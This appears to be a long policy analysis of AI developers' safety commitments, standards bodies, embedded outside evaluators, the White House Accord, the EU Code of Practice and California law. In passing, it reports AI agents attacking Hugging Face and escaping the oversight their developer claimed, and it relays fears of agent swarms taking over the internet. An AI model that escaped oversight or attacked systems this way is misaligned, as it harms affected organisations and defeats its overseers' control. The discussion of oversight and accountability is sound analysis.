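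Roberts and Ziosi concluded that bodies such as ISO should focus on established, "trailing-edge" problems and on management practices. Government AI safety institutes and industry groups could write detailed specifications for newer problems, such as how to test the latest models. ISO largely failed to set the standards for the internet, where engineers preferred a newer, faster organisation. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together. AI developers have no comparable reason to agree on safety, so Roberts and Ziosi still saw a role for the formal bodies, whose standards governments can write into law.

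Their conclusions plausibly apply beyond fairness, but they studied only that case and did not claim that it represents all of AI. Standards for dangerous biology may be easier to set because few governments disagree about whether a chatbot should help make a pathogen. However, a public committee cannot publish every detail of the test, which makes the work harder.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum avoids delays by admitting only companies that build frontier models. The companies promised in the July 2023 founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions to support best practice and standards. According to the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founding companies would arrange its charter, governance and funding, and an advisory board would help guide its priorities.

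Roberts and Ziosi think that the Forum's technical reports often function much like formal standards, and that organisations of this kind work more quickly and more closely with developers than formal standards bodies do. The reports cover topics such as how to assess dangerous capabilities and set thresholds. The Forum also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, and it runs the information-sharing agreement described earlier. It has no public system for inspecting members or penalising those that ignore its guidance.

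If meetings change how people in AI work, the Forum's are more likely to do so than SC 42's, because the Forum can bring together the staff who run the tests. A researcher who learns of a better test from a colleague at another company can use it the next week. But when companies share a practice, it is hard to tell whether the Forum was the cause, because researchers also read one another's papers and often change employers.

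Repeated contact could also spread looser norms. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all belonged to the Forum when they made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. There is no evidence that they discussed this there, and competition is enough to explain the change. But membership did not prevent it, and the companies could easily have copied it from one another's published policies.

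### A standards authority of the companies' own

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful models before their public release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Such a body is run by the industry, writes rules for its members and can penalise them, usually under a government regulator. Later that month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a similar body, and that its design would decide whether it worked.

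Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight. But a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

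On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the three companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. More specific standards could help, since so many disputes over those promises have been about vague wording. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, as the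 government centre at NIST does now. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He had been a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then a White House adviser on AI until June 2026.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Brokers obey FINRA because they could lose their business if they didn't. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes a rule cannot leave FINRA and stay in business. FINRA examines its members, fines them, and can suspend or expel firms and individuals.

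The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. American courts are wary of letting a private body shut down a business on its own authority, so government oversight limits FINRA's power but also helps make it lawful.

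| Feature | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who serve the public | No legal duty to join |
| Rules | SEC approves most of them | No government oversight planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not set out in September 2026 |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not set out in September 2026 |
| Money | Mostly from the industry | Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |

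Like FINRA, the plan relies on industry funding, but it has none of FINRA's known legal powers. Hassabis's reason for industry funding was that large-scale testing requires expensive computing power and skilled staff. Such funding alone need not make a regulator weak, since brokers fund FINRA. The risk is greater where the companies that pay can also replace the management or leave, and no outside agency can overrule them.

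The Authority could acquire some power without a law. Members might sign contracts that allow it to fine them, or insurers might require membership, as they do in the nuclear industry. But competitors who agree to punish one another, or to disadvantage companies outside the group, risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new rules, and said they could look like "moat digging". Antitrust law also made it difficult for the chemical industry to punish members of Responsible Care. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because the SEC supervises its rules.

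Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported, and wrote that the dispute was over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the answer too. His complaint of capture would be strongest if the Authority required models that posed little danger to undergo tests that only the richest developers could afford, and weaker if the requirements applied only to highly capable models, which few companies develop.

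Developers may be able to influence even a precise threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that one of his measures was perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, and a lower figure means better prediction. The result depends on the test text and on how each model divides words into pieces, so whoever sets those details and the limit will affect which developer has to stop first. A limit that stopped OpenAI while it was ahead would be strong evidence against capture.

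Amodei, one of the Authority's three sponsors, has since asked for legal powers that the Authority, as planned, would not have. On 30 November he urged Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators at AI companies, and to let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

By early December 2026 there was no credible report that the Authority had launched. On 3 December the White House said that the six signatories of its Accord, including all three sponsors, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Setting qualifications for auditors is one of the Authority's planned tasks, but unless it starts work within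 weeks, the companies will choose their auditors first.

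## Have the norms of AI developers changed?

Executives' and employees' statements about safety are the main evidence of their norms, but not all of these statements show belief. Some are just talk and require the speaker to give up nothing. Others are strategic and may disappear when they no longer serve the company. A statement is better evidence of belief if the speaker gives something up for it or repeats it in private.

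### A shared vocabulary

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the latest edition, twelve companies had published a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks have much the same structure. A company describes the severe harms it is watching for and how it tests its models for them, then lists its security measures, its safeguards on released models and its arrangements for accountability.

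No developer had published such a document before September 2023, so the change is real. But METR itself introduced the idea that year, and the Seoul commitments specified what a framework must contain, so the documents of many companies followed the same outline. Johnston's mimicking would produce this similarity even if the companies didn't believe in the norms. xAI adopted the language of thresholds, then released a model that exceeded a threshold it had set.

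The convergence is also incomplete. A December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories without a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks. The shared vocabulary is mostly not matched by action, but it helps critics, who can now check every document for the same parts.

### What employees signed

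In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter about the lack of safety oversight in their industry. They asked for a "right to warn" and better protection for whistleblowers, according to Robins-Early's Guardian article, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the count at 1,324 on his blog.

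The employees who signed the 2024 letter criticised their employers. Those who signed the 2026 letter asked the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and their bosses signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing was therefore much safer in 2026, so the larger number of signatures does not mean that a hundred times as many employees were willing to take the same risk.

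The letter probably expresses what many ordinary researchers believe, since they gain little by calling for tools that could slow their own work. It also suggests that employees can now voice this worry openly at work. But someone who wants full speed today could sign it, because it asks only for the ability to slow down. OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The endorsement was only talk, because it required nothing of OpenAI at the time.

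### Amodei's essay and the replies

Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown is harder to dismiss because he had changed his mind. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that the right place to start was transparency legislation, which would require companies to disclose their safety practices. By September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In November, he proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would include speed limits on AI systems building their own successors.

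He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents behaving the same way might be able to take over the entire internet. He did not cite any pledge or standards committee as a reason. If his norms changed, the cause seems to have been these events rather than inclusion in either.

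The essay may also have been strategic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto Romero noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage, which would suit a company near the front. But companies trying to reassure investors rarely warn that their kind of product could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November he also opposed weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause, which could cost Anthropic a lot of money. He probably believes what he wrote in his essays, though it also suits his company.

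The other chief executives committed to much less. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace" AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators, a commitment that outsiders could check. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Musk made no commitment.

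Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily held back a model, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Meta therefore acted more cautiously than its stated norm would require, whereas Musk endorsed a norm but did not promise to act on it.

Amodei thinks hiring helps good practice spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, rivals become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that applicants might praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead rivals about its importance. In either case, rivals would be adopting the practice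 to compete for staff, so they could copy it for years without coming to believe in it and drop it if recruits stopped asking about it.

### The promise to let evaluators in

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for a time, with access to its systems and staff. Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" so they could verify whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

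Earlier arrangements gave outsiders much less freedom. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic had already allowed some public criticism. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

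Six days after Amodei's essay, more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations published conditions for making such evaluations credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, did not meet the second condition. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic said it would itself pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

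Anthropic then announced a better arrangement on 15 October, saying that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

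| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | One or two set topics each, such as bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Apollo may talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
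| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove information in narrow categories | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Disputed cuts | METR can criticise them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR's access at Anthropic is also limited, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explained.

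OpenAI's terms improve on what it allowed in June but fall short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to. He also observed that none of the four groups would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like a contract to improve the models than an audit.

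Both companies made a concession by accepting a loss of control that they had resisted in private. Their resistance suggests that their leaders did not yet think outsiders were entitled to see and publish what they found. Anthropic's leaders may have come to believe this during negotiations, or they may have agreed because they got a better bargain. Strategy better explains OpenAI's decision, because the company was facing intense criticism over the Hugging Face attack and needed outside assessments to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

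### Where the limits loosened

Norms on military work have moved the other way. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to counter drones.

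Military contracts are valuable, so strategy explains much of this. Beliefs may have changed too. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security, and many people in the industry sincerely hold that view. Whether military work is less moderate depends on one's view of the armed forces concerned. As with Schwedler and Clark's Islamists, describing a company's position on each issue is more informative than giving it one label.

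Anthropic also worked with the Pentagon, but refused to let it use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence in the industry that a developer believes in its norms, because the company kept to its limits after the penalty was clear. The episode also shows that one developer's norm need not hold at its competitors.

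Private documents can be more revealing than public statements. In a February 2025 memo, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI employees to stop "building nanny products", according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. The memo is evidence of what he believed, but not of what all Google's managers did. CNBC also reported that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI later admitted that the release was "the wrong call". The admission may show that OpenAI's norms had improved, or that it wanted to end an embarrassing episode.

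Some safety researchers gave up good jobs over their concerns. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about AI's dangers. A resignation is strong evidence of what the employee believes but weaker evidence that the company's norms have loosened, because the employee's own norms may have become stricter instead. Departures can also change a company's norms without changing anyone's mind, because if the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average.

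### What companies ask lawmakers for

A company that praises regulation in speeches can oppose it when a bill is close to passing. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from frontier models. Anthropic objected to the first version, won some changes, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

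In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, a milder bill that became law. OpenAI did not back it, and asked the governor to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with the state's rules. Meta set up a political fund in California that summer to support candidates friendly to AI. OpenAI and Meta both praised SB 53 after the governor had signed it, when opposing it would have achieved nothing. The large developers seem to have said much less in public about SB 813, a bill on private bodies that would certify AI systems, so their response to that bill is little evidence of their norms.

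On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Altman had already told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, under a president who favoured less regulation, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's position has changed with the political climate, so the company is probably acting strategically. Its request for national rules also fits its earlier objection to each state writing its own.

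Anthropic's record is more consistent, but it too became more willing to support rules after they were softened. No bill had yet tested the stronger demands it made in November 2026. If Congress drafts a bill that would delay an Anthropic model, the company's choice between supporting it and asking for changes will be a better test.

Established companies may also favour rules because their rivals would find them harder to follow. An evaluation costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $20 billion, but half that of one that brings in $40 million. Amodei acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. China's Global Times, quoted by Romero, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to impose "regulatory monopolies". Willison noted that in July Anthropic had declined to sign a statement in favour of open models that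 other large developers supported. Anthropic called instead for action against industrial-scale distillation, meaning the use of one company's model to train a cheaper competitor.

This reading explains some positions better than others. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's business, even if it also made AI safer. Opposing limits on liability would not protect its business, and by giving METR employee-level access, Anthropic took on a burden that its rivals did not yet have. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also established companies in 2024, and they fought SB 1047 instead of welcoming it as an obstacle to smaller firms. A desire to burden rivals does not seem to be the main reason for the industry's positions, though it may influence which rules a company asks for.

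### When critics quote a promise back

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. It broke up the team in May 2024, amid reports that the team had never received that much. In July 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise. Altman replied that it was committed to giving at least a fifth of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. His reply reaffirmed the promise but changed its meaning, because "safety efforts" can include work that OpenAI would do anyway to make its products usable.

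A journalist had less success with Anthropic. In September 2023 the company had promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked what had happened to the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic also said its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised, and it did not restore the tests in response to the question.

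Altman's promise of employee-like access has become the fullest example. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni later wrote, as Mowshowitz quotes him, that he had watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already made the promise, but nobody had a good answer.

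When OpenAI announced its terms, critics inside and outside the industry quoted the promise again. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read employees' Slack messages to one another. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

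This closely resembles what Schimmelfennig found in the European Union. OpenAI disputed the scope and timing rather than arguing that outsiders should have less access than employees, which would have meant openly contradicting Altman. The promise probably helped evaluators get more access than they had in June, although the Accord and the Hugging Face attack also added pressure for this. But entrapment works through reputation, and OpenAI apparently preferred some embarrassment to granting full access.

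Critics with legal power have obtained more. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* describes a September 2025 letter in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware reminded OpenAI of its charitable mission to benefit humanity. The letter followed several deaths that relatives linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced parental controls two days earlier, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025), so the letter cannot have prompted them. The officials could block OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, and they let it proceed in October only after the company agreed to conditions, one of which kept a safety committee with the power to halt a release. OpenAI had a large reward to lose, so its agreement looks more like strategic calculation than embarrassment.

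California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported his claim that OpenAI had told the public its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, but had missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

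## Do commitments need the law behind them?

Critics who quoted Altman's promise back at OpenAI gained limited access for outside evaluators. State officials who could block the company's restructuring gained more. This suggests a promise is stronger when someone has legal power to enforce it. But legislators may treat a promise as a reason not to pass a law.

### A model of pledges and penalties

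*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model pairs of firms racing to develop a technology. A firm can act safely throughout, which costs money, or cut corners, which is free and faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and if both finish together, they share it. Firms also earn a smaller income during the race, and the faster firm gets more of it. A winner that cut corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

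Suppose cutting corners makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that we can ignore the other sums. Two reckless firms earn 1.5 times as much per round as two careful ones, but only if they avoid disaster. They therefore do better than two careful firms when:

1.5 × (1 − risk of disaster) > 1

When the risk is below about 33 per cent, the two firms would not gain from both being careful. Between about 33 and 78 per cent, both would gain if both were careful, but each is still tempted to race ahead of the other. Above about 78 per cent, being careful is the better choice even for a firm that thinks its rival is as likely to be reckless as careful.

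Han and colleagues then let firms offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both firms agree, and a firm that breaks it can suffer a penalty that slows its development. Either the rival imposes the penalty, which also slows the rival somewhat, or an outside institution does. A firm that never commits can take risks without penalty.

They calculated which strategies would spread among 100 firms that tend to copy their more successful competitors. When the risk was low, most firms declined to commit and cut corners openly. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to commit, keep the promise, punish cheats, and cut corners against any rival that refused to commit. At higher risks, most firms were careful without committing. Penalising all risk-taking worked less well, because it also discouraged risks that were worth taking.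 When the penalty was inefficient, slowing the punisher as much as the cheat, some firms committed and then cheated.

The commitments in this model are voluntary only in that firms can decline to make them. Firms are penalized for breaking them, so the result supports commitments that are more like contracts than like the White House pledges of 2023. The model also assumes that the rival or the institution can see which firms neglected safety, and it counts only the firms' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want firms to be careful at much lower levels of risk than the model implies.

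### Two firms and a fine

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how large a penalty has to be. Two firms are about to release models, and each can finish its safety tests or skip them. The table shows Firm A's profit in billions of dollars, and Firm B faces the same choice.

| Firm A's choice | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 4 |
| Skip, with no penalty | 14 | 6 |
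| Skip, with an expected penalty of 5 | 9 | 1 |

Without a penalty, A earns more by skipping the tests, whether or not B runs them. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. A pledge with no penalty doesn't change these payoffs unless breaking it embarrasses the firms enough that they lose customers or staff.

Now suppose both firms sign an agreement with a $10 billion fine for skipping tests. If a firm that skips them has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $5 billion, and testing becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $1 billion and both firms go back to skipping tests.

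Such an agreement raises each firm's profit from 6 to 10, so both have a reason to accept it. But A should sign only if B does. If A alone were bound, it would test and earn 4, while B would skip testing and earn 14. The successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model has the same condition, and so does Anthropic's revised policy, which makes the company's duties to delay depend partly on its rivals.

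### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets no penalty for breaking it. The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces most of the one-page text, which describes four layers of control. CNA reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates.

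| Layer | What the Accord describes | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
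| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. By January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced agreements with outside evaluators, so they have little to do to meet the hiring deadline, which is a better test of the other four signatories.

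Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and creates no certification process. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards. Even that carries some legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

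In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who worked for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for threats to national security criticised the Accord's wording. When that committee negotiates safeguards with a company, the law requires them to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote instead that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody can prove that a company has broken the Accord by failing to adopt them.

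This criticism is slightly too harsh, because a later sentence in the Accord, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", is a promise. The real problem is that a company could keep it with almost any auditor and almost any controls.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, pointed out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit a developer, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might even help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, so stricter qualifications for auditors could bring it business. But her objection is sound, because Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was a consultancy with which it already had a joint business,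 and the Accord does not rule that out.

Juan Londono (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He considered the Accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Breaking the Accord may still carry some penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise. The agency would also have to choose to act, and its chairman is one of the four officials leading the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy.

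One argument for a flexible agreement, published in the National Law Review, is that developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. This is a good reason to let companies and auditors choose the tests, but it does not justify leaving out a penalty for failing to do any.

### The EU Code of Practice

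Companies can choose whether to sign the European Code of Practice, but they must obey the law behind it. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in Europe to document them, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

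The Code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter is much like the frameworks developers had already written for themselves. A signatory writes a document setting out how it will assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and explains why. The main difference from a voluntary framework is that the company must give the document to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, along with a report on each model the chapter covers. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

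A company that signs the Code can show more simply that it complies with the Act. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, while a company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

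Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint is odd, because the Code's main benefit is to reduce uncertainty. The second is stronger, since the Code is much more detailed than the law and a company might find a cheaper way to comply. But refusing to sign did not release Meta from any duty in the Act.

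xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. So it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It is surprising that xAI accepted the safety chapter, given how poorly reviewers rated its own framework. The company may have reasoned that the Act would require most of the same work anyway.

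Mistral signed the whole Code, yet by June 2026 it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. This does not necessarily breach the Code, which requires a signatory to publish a summary of its framework only where that is needed to deal with a risk. A regulator may therefore know more about a company's safety practice than the public does. That helps if the regulator uses what it knows, but outsiders can no longer check for themselves whether the company has kept its promise.

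On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

These powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to judge them. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case in December 2023. But the powers continue to apply after a company has signed, which matters because Short and Toffel found that US facilities were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when they were inspected frequently.

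### California makes developers keep their own rules

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

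The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

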